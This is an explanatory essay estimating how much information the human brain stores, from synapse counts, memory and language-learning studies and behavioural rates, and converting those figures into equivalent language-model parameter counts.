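Some neurons connect through gap junctions, channels that let ions flow directly between cells. These electrical synapses pass signals in a fraction of a millisecond, often in both directions, and can transmit voltage changes too small to cause a spike. Their strength can vary. In the crab's heart circuit, dopamine probably acts on gap junctions to keep the neurons synchronised while serotonin changes the rhythm, according to *Dopamine maintains network synchrony via direct modulation of gap junctions*.

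A lasting, learned change in the strength of an electrical synapse would count as storage, but electrical synapses are less common than chemical ones. If there were one for every 100 chemical synapses and each held 3 bits, electrical synapses would add 6 × 10¹² bits, or 0.5%, to the total.

Active neurons also create electric fields that slightly change the voltage of their neighbours. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which a wave of activity crossed between two physically separated pieces of hippocampus, and cancelling the field stopped the wave. In other experiments, fields changed a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts. A neuron needs a change of about 15 millivolts to reach its firing threshold, but the smaller change could still influence when it fired. An electric field can't store a memory because it lasts only as long as the activity that creates it.

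### Carlsmith's allowance for these signals

Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain adds nothing for glia or for other signals outside ordinary synapses. He leaves them out mainly because each is slower than ordinary signalling between neurons, less precise in its targets, less common, or less clearly important to what the brain does.

A nerve ending, for example, may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides, so at one spike per second it releases a packet about every seven minutes. The packets affect groups of cells. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that such global signals can be very important without adding much to the computation a model needs.

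For glia, he also argues from energy use, citing an estimate that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. AI Impacts' *Glial Signaling* argues that if glia could do comparable computation with so little energy, they would probably take up most of the brain, which they don't.

Only some of these reasons apply to storage. Slowness is not a drawback, since a state that rarely changes may store information better than one that changes often. Energy use is weak evidence, because holding a state may take much less energy than sending signals. Precision and number are more relevant, because they limit how many separate values a signal can set.

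Carlsmith also relies heavily on his impression that computational neuroscientists treat these signals as secondary, though he acknowledges that outdated assumptions or experimental limits might explain that view. The worm atlas, published three years later, somewhat weakens the argument from speed. The signals may also vary more in precision than the word "global" suggests, since serotonin can have opposite effects on a worm's movement depending on where neurons release it, according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*.

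### What such estimates might leave out

Artificial neurons descend from a 1943 model in which a neuron is either on or off (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, 2025). Critics argue that this simplification leaves out most of what neurons do. Feng and Du (2026), in *Brain Learning Principles Utilizing Non-Ideal Factors in Neural Circuits*, claim that a complete physical model of one neuron needs tens of thousands of state variables. At 20,000 per neuron, a model of the whole brain would need 1.7 × 10¹⁵ state variables, more than eight times the brain's estimated number of synapses.

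That objection mainly concerns computation. A detailed simulation must track voltages and ion concentrations, but most of these change too quickly to store a memory. Feng and Du propose a learning principle in which broadcast signals guide small random changes in the strength of connections. Under this principle, synapses would still store most of what the brain learns.

Marder raised another objection about computation, telling Carlsmith that processes lasting from milliseconds to years constantly interact. If a simulation had to update the slow processes as often as the fast ones, it could need far more computing power, but that wouldn't mean the brain holds more information. Electrical synapses could also add computation, because a model might have to update them 1,000 times a second, while an ordinary synapse needs an update only when a spike arrives, about once a second. At that rate,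 electrical synapses would take up most of the computation unless they were at least 1,000 times rarer than ordinary ones.

Konrad Kording's objection also applies to capacity. He suggested to Carlsmith that learning might adjust ion channels, which greatly outnumber synapses. Channels of the same kind on the same stretch of membrane act together, so counting every channel would exaggerate the storage. A better count is the number of densities that learning could set, one for each kind of channel on each stretch. If each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons had 100 branches, with ten kinds of channel on each branch, the cortex would have 1.6 × 10¹³ settings.

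Eric Jonas went further and said that no argument had convinced him of a limit on how much state a neuron can store. His objection is only about capacity, and counting known parts can't refute it. But as with RNA, the capacity to store more information isn't evidence that the brain uses that capacity.

The table compares these possibilities, with 3 bits for each setting.

| Possible store | Settings | Added to physical capacity |
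|---|---|---|
| 100 receptor settings in each of 500 cell types | 50,000 | Almost nothing |
| Electrical synapses, 1% as many as chemical ones | 2 × 10¹² | 0.5% |
| 100 receptor settings in every neuron | 8.6 × 10¹² | 2% |
| Ten channel settings on each branch in the cortex | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 4% |
| One neuromodulator setting at every synapse | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 55% |

The last row would matter only if learning adjusted each synapse's sensitivity to a neuromodulator separately from its weight. The upper end of the range for glia already allows for one extra value at every synapse, so adding another here would need separate evidence. Without that row, generous allowances for receptors, channels and electrical synapses add only about 7% in total. The multiplier for these signals is therefore 1, with a range of 1 to 1.1, which leaves physical capacity at about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits and retrievable capacity at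 about 1.1 × 10¹⁴.

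## Estimates from what people remember and learn

Researchers estimate how much a person has learned by testing what people retain from a known amount of material, converting the result into bits and scaling it up to a lifetime. Counting synapses instead shows how much a brain could hold. Merkle, in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, prefers testing memory because it avoids guesses about the brain's hardware.

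### From a test score to a lifetime total

For his 1986 estimate of about 10⁹ bits, Landauer drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes to days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory could help.

The conversion into bits has to allow for what people could guess. If a question has four equally likely answers, someone who learns the right one gains 2 bits. If common sense already rules out two of the answers, the gain is only 1 bit. So where he could, Landauer used the difference in scores between people who had studied the material and people who hadn't.

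After dividing by study time, he found that people learned about 2 bits per second, whatever the material. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would take in 42 million bits a year, or 2.9 billion in 70 years. Forgetting a steady 1.2% a year would reduce the total to about 2 billion bits, the lifetime figure that *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) attributes to Landauer. Forgetting 4% a year would reduce it to about 1 billion. He also estimated how much information people need for the things they do from memory, and again got totals around 10⁹ bits.

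The main weakness of this estimate is that it extrapolates from short experiments. Volunteers concentrating on a task probably learn faster than most people do for most of the day, and they may forget much of the material within a year. If they remember only a tenth of it after a year, the lifetime total drops to about 3 × 10⁸ bits.

People remember pictures surprisingly well, and tests of this memory give a similar rate. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973), Lionel Standing showed people up to 10,000 pictures for five seconds each. Two days later, they saw pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and picked the old one about 83% of the time. They would get the same score by remembering 66% of the pictures and guessing on the rest.

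Brady and colleagues (2008) tested memory for finer details in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*. Volunteers looked at pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each. Afterward, they picked the picture they had seen 92% of the time when the alternative was a different kind of object, 88% when it was another object of the same kind, and 87% when it was the same object in a different state or position.

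To turn such scores into bits, suppose the brain gives every picture a random code, and a new picture seems familiar if its code matches any stored one. With 2,500 pictures stored, keeping false matches to 1% requires 250,000 possible codes, or about 18 bits per code. But the brain doesn't need to remember the order of the pictures, and an unordered collection of codes takes only about 8 bits per picture. That works out to 2.7 bits per second of viewing for the 2,500 objects, and about 1 bit per second for Standing's pictures if people stored two-thirds of them.

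The 1% error rate is an assumption, and each halving of it adds one bit per picture. A recognition test also can't measure memory for details it doesn't cover, so people may have stored more than 8 bits. Still, the tests make it hard to argue that people stored thousands of bits per picture, since their performance didn't require that much.

### Learning a language

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how much information people store when they learn a language. They divided the language into parts, estimated how many bits a learner needs for each, and added them up. Their best guess was about 12.5 million bits.

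Word meanings account for about 12 million of those bits, at roughly 300 bits for each of 40,000 words. The sounds of the words take about 400,000 bits and grammar only about 700. The number of words is fairly certain, since *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that a 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000. The 300 bits per meaning is much less certain because it depends on how finely people distinguish meanings. At 1,000 bits per meaning, the total would be about 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes.

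Xie and Alanwar also report that a person hears or reads 30 million to 400 million words by age 20. On Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate, each of those words therefore adds an average of 0.03 to 0.4 bits to the person's knowledge of the language. Most sentences teach little about the language because they use words and grammar the person already knows.

The language estimate covers the meanings of words but not facts about the world. Someone who knows the words "Paris", "capital" and "France" still has to learn that Paris is the capital of France. The estimate is therefore consistent with Landauer's total, even though it is only about 1% as large.

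### An upper limit from behaviour

Another approach is to measure how quickly people can use information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second. One of its examples is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second.

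The measure counts only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder doesn't.

Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks that need little or no movement. A record-holder in blindfolded speedcubing studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes and solving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion memorised the order of 52 cards, which amounts to 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second.

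The table converts some of their rates into the total a person would accumulate by learning at that rate day and night for 100 years and forgetting nothing.

| Task | Bits per second | Total after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits |
| Typing English | 10 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ bits |
| Speaking | 39 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits |
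| Reading English | 28 to 45 | 0.9 to 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits |

Zheng and Meister give a lifetime total of 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. They describe this as the total for someone learning at the speed of a card-memorising champion, but it corresponds to a rate of 10 bits per second. The champion's rate gives 7 gigabytes, and the fastest reading rate gives 18 gigabytes.

These totals are upper limits because behavioural rates include information that people process but don't learn. A typist handles 36,000 bits in an hour and may remember almost nothing of the text. The memory champions had to retain their digits and cards for only minutes. Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second comes closer to measuring learning, because some of his tests took place days later.

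The rates also depend on what a person already knows. A typist handles only 10 bits per second because knowing English makes each character easy to predict. For someone who knew no English and thought all 26 letters equally likely, each letter would carry 4.7 bits. A small child may therefore have more to learn from a sentence than an adult does, though the child probably takes in less of it.

### What conscious behaviour may miss

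Markus Meister answers the objection that fingers and mouths are slow by arguing, in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that information enters the brain through the early stages of perception at about the same rate. The speedcuber's performance supports this, since he took in the cube's arrangement before he had to solve it.

People with exceptional memories are a harder test of the limit. Zheng and Meister discuss a 1970 report of someone who could mentally combine two random-dot images seen on different days. Each image had 10,000 dots and was shown for two minutes, which implies about 80 bits per second. They doubt the report because no supporting experiments followed. Even if it were true, it would raise the limit only eightfold.

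Their measure also leaves out signals that people use without being aware of them. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". He later co-wrote a published comment disputing the figure. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, makes a similar objection and estimates that describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second. (His company, Paradromics, develops brain implants and so has an interest in the answer.)

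This is a good objection to 10 bits per second as a limit on everything the nervous system does. It is a weaker objection to the estimate of stored information, because the brain doesn't have to remember every posture. A short program can send commands to a robot's joints for years without getting longer. The brain does have to store the skill of moving, but neither the information rate of posture nor a memory test measures how many bits that takes.

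Unconscious learning is more of a problem for the lifetime total, because people see a huge number of images and the brain might learn from them in ways that no memory test would reveal. Zheng and Meister point to an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw edges within about 20 degrees of vertical on either side, a range of 40 degrees instead of the full 180. Learning that the range had narrowed takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

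The brain may learn this lesson in thousands of places, but it is still only 2 bits of information because the same lesson applies everywhere in the visual field. The example covers one simple visual feature, but learning to recognise a friend's face or tell a cough from a laugh must take more than 2 bits. Zheng and Meister do not measure how much more.

The brain could learn far more than 10 bits per second without running out of space, so its capacity doesn't settle the question either. Its estimated retrievable capacity of 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bits is enough to store 35,000 bits per second for a century. The brain must still discard most of what it sees. According to Xie and Alanwar, one human retina sends it roughly 10⁷ bits per second, which would fill its estimated physical capacity of 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits in three and a half years.

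### Using a language model for comparison

Artificial networks offer a way to estimate knowledge that memory tests miss. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, compared people with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and concluded that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁰ bits. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the estimate was part of a forecast of the hardware it would need.)

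GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Byrnes guesses that it could shrink to 100 gigabytes and work almost as well. He then guesses that it contains 100 times as much information as any one person about the subjects they share, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. Dividing 100 gigabytes by 100 gives an estimate of 1 gigabyte for the person.

Based on brain scans and studies of brain damage, he estimates that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores this kind of knowledge. If the rest stores information at the same density, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. He thinks other regions add comparatively little. Dividing 10 gigabytes by 100 trillion synapses gives roughly 0.001 bits per synapse, or 0.0004 with the central estimate of 200 trillion synapses.

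The guess of 100 gigabytes for GPT-3 is reasonable, since it could memorise about 80 gigabytes at the 3.65 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in much smaller models. No measurement supports the claim that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much as a person, and the result depends directly on that claim. If GPT-3 held only as much as a person does on the same subjects, the whole cortex would hold 1,000 gigabytes.

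A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the comparison is circular because it assumes that a 2022 language model already had all the information needed for human-level language ability. Jacob Cannell, who read a draft, thought it implausible that GPT-3 held more information than a person, since people are more capable. Byrnes replied that people are better at working out how to do something new, and that this ability depends more on how they learn than on how much they have stored.

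He also asked what hundreds of gigabytes of extra information could be about. Artificial networks can already recognise speech, produce speech, pick out objects in images and control robots at least decently, and he believes each could fit into less than a gigabyte. Four such networks would hold at most 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, which happens to match Zheng and Meister's total for a century. These networks are the best available guide to how much information unconscious skills take, but a weak one, since decent performance may take much less information than human performance.

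As a check, Byrnes calculated that storing 10 gigabytes in 25 years would mean learning 100 bits every second, day and night, which seemed too high to him. That rate is ten times Zheng and Meister's and 50 times Landauer's, so 10 gigabytes seems high unless most learning is unconscious.

In June 2024, however, Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. One of them, Kim Peek, had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text of those books would compress to about 3 gigabytes, but he noted that Peek also remembered phone books, which are harder to compress, and wondered whether Peek had stored images of the pages too.

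Peek's books alone don't require such a large increase. If each had 500,000 characters at 1 bit per character, all 9,000 would contain 4.5 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.6 gigabytes. Learning them would take 21 years of 16-hour days at 10 bits per second, or less than five years at the fastest reading rate in the table. A limit of 100 gigabytes is better understood as a wide safety margin. Reaching it in 25 years would mean storing 1,000 bits every second, far faster than anyone has learned in an experiment.

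### How much can be innate

Some of the information that shapes an adult brain comes from genes. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ bases, and each holds at most 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister call this a vast overestimate of what the genome contributes to the brain, because only a small fraction of the bases encode genes and not all genes are active in the brain.

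Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain general rules for wiring instead. Choosing one neuron out of 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰), or about 36 bits. Listing the target of each of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses would therefore take about 7 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than a million times what the genome can hold.

One such rule, to connect two types of neuron, can still determine millions of synapses, just as a short program can draw a detailed pattern. The limit also applies only to information in the genes. Chance during development adds variation to the wiring, so a complete description of a newborn's brain could take far more than 6 × 10⁹ bits.

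Innate information doesn't count as stored information, and including all of it would only raise Zheng and Meister's total from about 4 gigabytes to just under 5.

### A range for stored information

| Source | What the estimate covers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mollica and Piantadosi | One language | 1.25 × 10⁷ |
| Landauer | Facts and experiences, after forgetting | About 10⁹ |
| Zheng and Meister | Everything learned at 10 bits per second for a century | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
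| Byrnes, 2023 | Upper limit on all learned information | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Byrnes, 2024 | Upper limit, allowing for exceptional memories | 8 × 10¹¹ |

A reasonable estimate of what an adult has stored is 10¹⁰ bits, within a range of 10⁹ to 10¹². The lower end is Landauer's figure, because his tests mostly missed skills and perceptual knowledge. The central value adds about a gigabyte for those, a guess based on the size of artificial networks that do similar things. The upper end is close to Byrnes's revised limit.

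In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, Peter Cook (2026) argues that because a lifetime's memories take up less than 4 gigabytes (3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits), the brain must interleave them on a massive scale. Memories may well share synapses, but the small total isn't evidence that they do. At 0.3 recallable bits per synapse, 4 gigabytes would need only about 0.05% of the brain's synapses, leaving plenty of room to keep every memory separate. Even 10¹² bits would use less than 1% of the estimated retrievable capacity.

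## Converting brain capacity into model parameters

An adult's estimated 10¹⁰ bits of stored information would fit in a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Matching the brain's estimated physical capacity would take about 300 trillion parameters. The two figures differ only because they start from different measures of capacity.

### Measuring bits per parameter

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Under Shannon's theory, the shortest code for a token that has probability p takes −log₂(p) bits. Morris and colleagues used this to work out how much their networks had memorised. Without a trained network, each of their random tokens takes 11 bits to write down. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, writing it down takes only 1 bit, so the network must hold the other 10. For N strings of S tokens, each drawn from V symbols, the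 total is

memorised bits = N × S × log₂(V) + sum of log₂(p) over all tokens,

where p is the probability that the network gives to each correct token.

The networks had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters in one to eight layers, and each trained for a million steps. Capacity grew almost in proportion to size, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual designs stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the average by only 9%.

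Applying this rate to the brain is a long extrapolation, because a network with the brain's capacity would be over a million times larger than any of these. Morris and colleagues checked the rate indirectly on networks with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters. They used capacity and dataset size to predict how well a simple test could detect whether a passage was in the training data. The predicted scores were 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Measured scores came within 0.03 of the lowest and highest predictions, but one was 0.09 below the middle prediction. These results support using the rate fairly well at a billion parameters, but less well at 30 trillion.

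Before this work, the usual figure was 2 bits per parameter, from experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li that used invented facts instead of random strings. Answering a question about a fact may be harder than continuing a string, which could explain some of the difference. In practice, the two rates are close. A founding year with about 500 possible values contains 9 bits of information, which would take 4.5 parameters to store at the older rate and 2.5 at the newer one.

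*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reverses this reasoning by estimating a model's size from how well it answers factual questions. Nobody can deduce the founding year of an obscure museum, so a model that gives it correctly has probably stored it. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, and the final analysis uses 1,311 of them. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores.

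OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5.5, but its score implies about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates above a trillion are unreliable because only two of the open models are that large. Estimates can also be too low for models that often decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters and the older Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion, a difference the paper attributes to refusals.

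The test measures the share of questions a model gets right, so it can't show whether 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter is correct. It does suggest that the rate is stable. Between 2023 and 2026, newer open models answered hardly any more of these factual questions correctly than older ones of the same size, although small models became much better at reasoning.

### From bits to parameters

The table converts several estimates of the brain's capacity into model parameters at both rates. The central estimates are the ones reached so far from synapse counts, network models and tests of human memory.

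| Capacity | Bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Physical, central estimate | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Retrievable, 10¹⁴ synapses at 1 bit | 10¹⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Retrievable, central estimate | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 5.5 × 10¹³ |
| Stored, Byrnes's two upper limits | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ to 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁰ to 5 × 10¹¹ |
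| Stored, central estimate | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ |

Assuming 2 bits per parameter instead of 3.6 raises every result by a factor of 1.8, while using the brain's physical capacity instead of its stored information raises results by a factor of 110,000. Better measurements of how many bits a parameter stores would therefore do little to narrow the range.

The rows for physical capacity compare the brain's possible states with the bits a model can recall. If possible states are counted for both, the equivalent number of parameters depends on how many bits each parameter uses. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) compares synapses to the 4-bit weights that newer AI hardware supports, which have 16 possible values each. The brain's physical capacity corresponds to 2.8 × 10¹⁴ of those weights, or to 6.9 × 10¹³ parameters of 16 bits.

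Retrievable capacity is the fairest match for the rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, because both measure what a network can recall. At that rate, the brain corresponds to about 31 trillion parameters. That is roughly seven times the estimated size of GPT-5.5, or 2 to 20 times given the uncertainty in that estimate.

### Why one synapse isn't one parameter

An artificial network can use the same parameter in many places. Suppose an image-recognition network applies an edge detector with 25 weights at 100,000 positions in a picture. The network needs 25 parameters for this, but a brain that had to learn the detector separately at each position would need 2.5 million synapses. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes expects that hundreds of thousands of small patches of the primary visual cortex each learn separately to process their own part of the scene.

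Weight sharing can't account for most of the gap between synapses and stored information. Byrnes puts the visual cortex at 18% of the neocortex, so removing every synapse in it would lower the total by less than a fifth. He says he has no equally simple explanation for most of the rest. Language models also reuse their parameters at every position in a text, but the brain can do the same with its synapses because people hear words one after another.

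A more general explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store. A computer keeps a number in memory and sends it to the processor when needed, but information stored in a synapse can only be used at that synapse. Byrnes suggests that if 1,000 calculations use the same bit, the brain may need 1,000 synapses to hold it. 1,000 also happens to be the ratio of 10¹⁴ synapses to his original limit of 10¹¹ bits. With the central estimates of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 10¹⁰ stored bits, each bit would need 20,000 synapses. The idea is plausible, but nobody has measured how many copies of each bit the brain keeps.

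The brain may also need spare capacity to learn. Byrnes added this point in 2024, after deciding that he had confused the information a brain holds with the information it could hold. He suggests that a learner keeps track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. For example, a child who hears a new word might need room for several possible meanings before settling on one.

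This would explain why engineers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. It might also help explain how people learn from so little data. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. A 20-year-old who has heard or read 400 million words has about 500,000 synapses for each word. Even if only a tenth of the synapses are used for language, that leaves 50,000 per word.

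But spare capacity alone doesn't make a network learn well. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised individual passages while they had spare capacity, and began to learn general patterns only once the text contained more information than they could hold. If the brain's surplus synapses help it to generalise from few examples, it must use them differently from how these networks use spare capacity.

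A trained model can also be much smaller than the network that learned it. Morris and colleagues note that engineers can round a language model's parameters to fewer than 2 bits each and keep much of its usefulness. The same rounding would make a network lose some of its data if it had memorized random strings up to its full capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. Ordinary language models therefore seem to need only part of their capacity for what they do well. The same may be true of the brain. If so, a model that only has to use what a person knows could be far smaller than one that has to learn it.

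### Byrnes and Cannell on compression

Byrnes concluded in 2023 that one high-end gaming graphics card would probably be enough to run human-level AI. He originally estimated that the brain holds 10 gigabytes of information, and the card can read 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could read all of that information 100 times a second. He also argued that a program wouldn't need to read everything for every thought. A person may look at a painting and fail to connect it with an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing, which suggests that most memories are inactive at any given moment.

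Byrnes's revised limit of 100 gigabytes weakens the argument somewhat, because the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory and could read 100 gigabytes only ten times a second. He says he had already allowed for errors of this size and that his conclusion stands.

Jacob Cannell's main objection, as Byrnes summarises it, is that a compact memory takes more computation to use. If so, compressing the brain's contents would greatly increase the computation needed to run the model. A long comment under Byrnes's post makes the same case in more detail. According to the comment, the brain may hold much less information than its synapses suggest, but this doesn't tell us how large an efficient network would be.

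The comment gives the example of storing a three-dimensional scene. A small neural network can hold the scene, but it has to use all of its parameters to look up any one point. A branching index takes up far more space but leads to the right point in a few steps. A network with a million parameters would use all of them for each lookup, while an index with a million entries would need about 20 steps, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. On this view, the brain resembles the index because it has a vast number of connections but uses few of them at a time.

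Graphics cards work best when they can fetch a parameter once and use it in many calculations, so they are poorly suited to a brain-like network, which would use most of its parameters only occasionally. The comment estimates that running a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would mean reading 10¹⁴ bytes per second from memory, which would take about 100 of Byrnes's cards.

Byrnes replies that if extra synapses saved computation, the brain should do more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3 does. He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one token and learn from it. The parts of the cortex that do similar work use about 3 × 10¹² FLOP in 0.3 seconds, his rough figure for the length of a thought. By this measure, GPT-3 is ten times as efficient as the brain.

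The calculation is too uncertain to settle the argument. The comment puts GPT-3 at about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP and the cortex at anywhere from 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹², so the brain could use anywhere from just over a third as much compute as GPT-3 to almost four times as much. The comparison also treats one thought as equivalent to one token. If a thought is worth 100 tokens, the brain is far more efficient.

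A better argument for Cannell's side is that people learn language from perhaps 100 to 1,000 times less data than GPT-3 did. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so the brain may have so many synapses because it is easier to add synapses than to get more experience. If so, compressing the brain's contents would save space but make learning slower. That matters for any AI that must keep learning, as Byrnes himself expects human-level AI to do.

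Byrnes's best reply is that learning and thinking don't have to use the same memory. He guesses that the unlikely hypotheses matter for fewer than 1% of the spikes that pass through synapses, and that a much smaller, compressed model could handle the rest. A computer could keep a large memory for learning and a small one for everything else. The argument doesn't depend on the exact percentage, as long as most thinking involves no learning.

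Current AI models partly support both sides. Rounding parameters to fewer bits saves memory and also speeds up calculation, as Gros notes. Compression therefore doesn't always require extra computation, and the comment's claim that efficient circuits are never compact goes too far. But 41 of the 93 open models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the model's parameters for each token. Among these models, total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in factual knowledge, while the number of parameters active for each token explained only 41%. Their developers have made the trade that Cannell attributes to the brain, using more storage to get more knowledge without a matching increase in computation.

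Such a design could let a model match the brain's size without a proportional increase in computation. If a network with 31 trillion parameters used 1% of them for each token, it would need less than twice as much computation per token as GPT-3, which uses all of its 175 billion. It would still have to keep all 31 trillion readily accessible. At 4 bits each, they would take up about 15 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than 600 of Byrnes's graphics cards.

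Cannell's objection is therefore more convincing about memory than about computation. If Byrnes is right that a trained model can do without the brain's spare capacity, a few billion parameters could hold what an adult has learned, and a few hundred billion would be enough even for his higher limit. A model that has to learn from as little experience as a person does might need tens of trillions. No experiment has yet shown how much of the brain's spare capacity such learning requires.

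## Why published estimates differ, and how the errors combine

Published figures for the memory capacity of the human brain run from about 10⁹ bits to 10⁸⁴³², a number with 8,433 digits. Most of this range arises because authors count different things, and the rest comes largely from mistakes in arithmetic and citation. Uncertainty about the brain itself explains little of it. The figures are easier to compare in bits. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, a petabyte 8 × 10¹⁵ and an exabyte 8 × 10¹⁸.

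### Counting arrangements instead of bits

Wang, Liu and Wang (2003) give the largest estimate of the brain's capacity, 10⁸⁴³² bits, in *Discovering the Capacity of Human Memory*. They argue that the brain stores knowledge in the connections between neurons.

One neuron could connect to 1,000 of 100 billion neurons in about 10⁸⁴³² ways. Picking the 1,000 partners one after another gives (10¹¹)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10¹¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. Each set of partners appears in about 10²⁵⁶⁸ different orders, so the number of distinct sets is about 10¹¹⁰⁰⁰ / 10²⁵⁶⁸ = 10⁸⁴³².

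The information in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible arrangements, not the number itself. Ten synapses with 1,048,576 possible arrangements hold only 20 bits, and a neuron with 10⁸⁴³² possible sets of partners holds about 28,000. For 100 billion neurons, the total is 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits. Even that is too high, because it assumes that every axon can reach every neuron in the brain. Given the limited reach of real axons, the wiring probably holds between 1.5 and 3.2 bits per synapse.

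Physics also rules out the published figure. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), a paper on physical limits to self-measurement, gives 8 × 10⁶⁷ bits as the theoretical ceiling for a brain-sized surface. This is about 53 orders of magnitude above the number of synapses, too high to help us choose between more realistic estimates.

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, do take the logarithm but start with an enormous number of states. In their model, small groups of neurons store information as repeating patterns of electrical activity. Two patterns count as different if the timing of a spike differs by as little as the Planck time (5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds), which they treat as the physical limit.

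Ma and Guo's conservative estimate for the brain is 8.24 petabytes, or about 153 bits for each of the model's 4.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Measuring time in milliseconds, roughly the length of a spike, would divide the number of distinguishable moments by about 2 × 10⁴⁰, removing around 134 of the 153 bits. Ma and Guo accept that nobody knows the real resolution and suggest that it might be between an attosecond and a picosecond. But even a picosecond is about a billionth of the length of a spike.

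Their higher estimate is 7.48 exabytes, about 900 times as much, and assumes that the groups nest inside larger groups. They defend it with Landauer's principle (named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, not the psychologist who estimated human memory), which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. By their calculation, a brain with this capacity would need at least 2.37 watts for computing, and about 3 watts are available. This shows only that the estimate is consistent with the principle, as any smaller estimate would also be.

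These patterns also end when the neurons stop firing, so they are part of the brain's working state, not lasting storage.

### Counting everything that passes through

In 1958, the mathematician John von Neumann estimated the brain's memory capacity at about 10²⁰ bits. According to *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, this is an estimate of all the impulses that the brain's neurons conduct in a lifetime. If 10 billion neurons each take in 14 bits per second for 2 billion seconds (about 63 years), the total is 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits. The brain would need that much capacity only if it never forgot anything.

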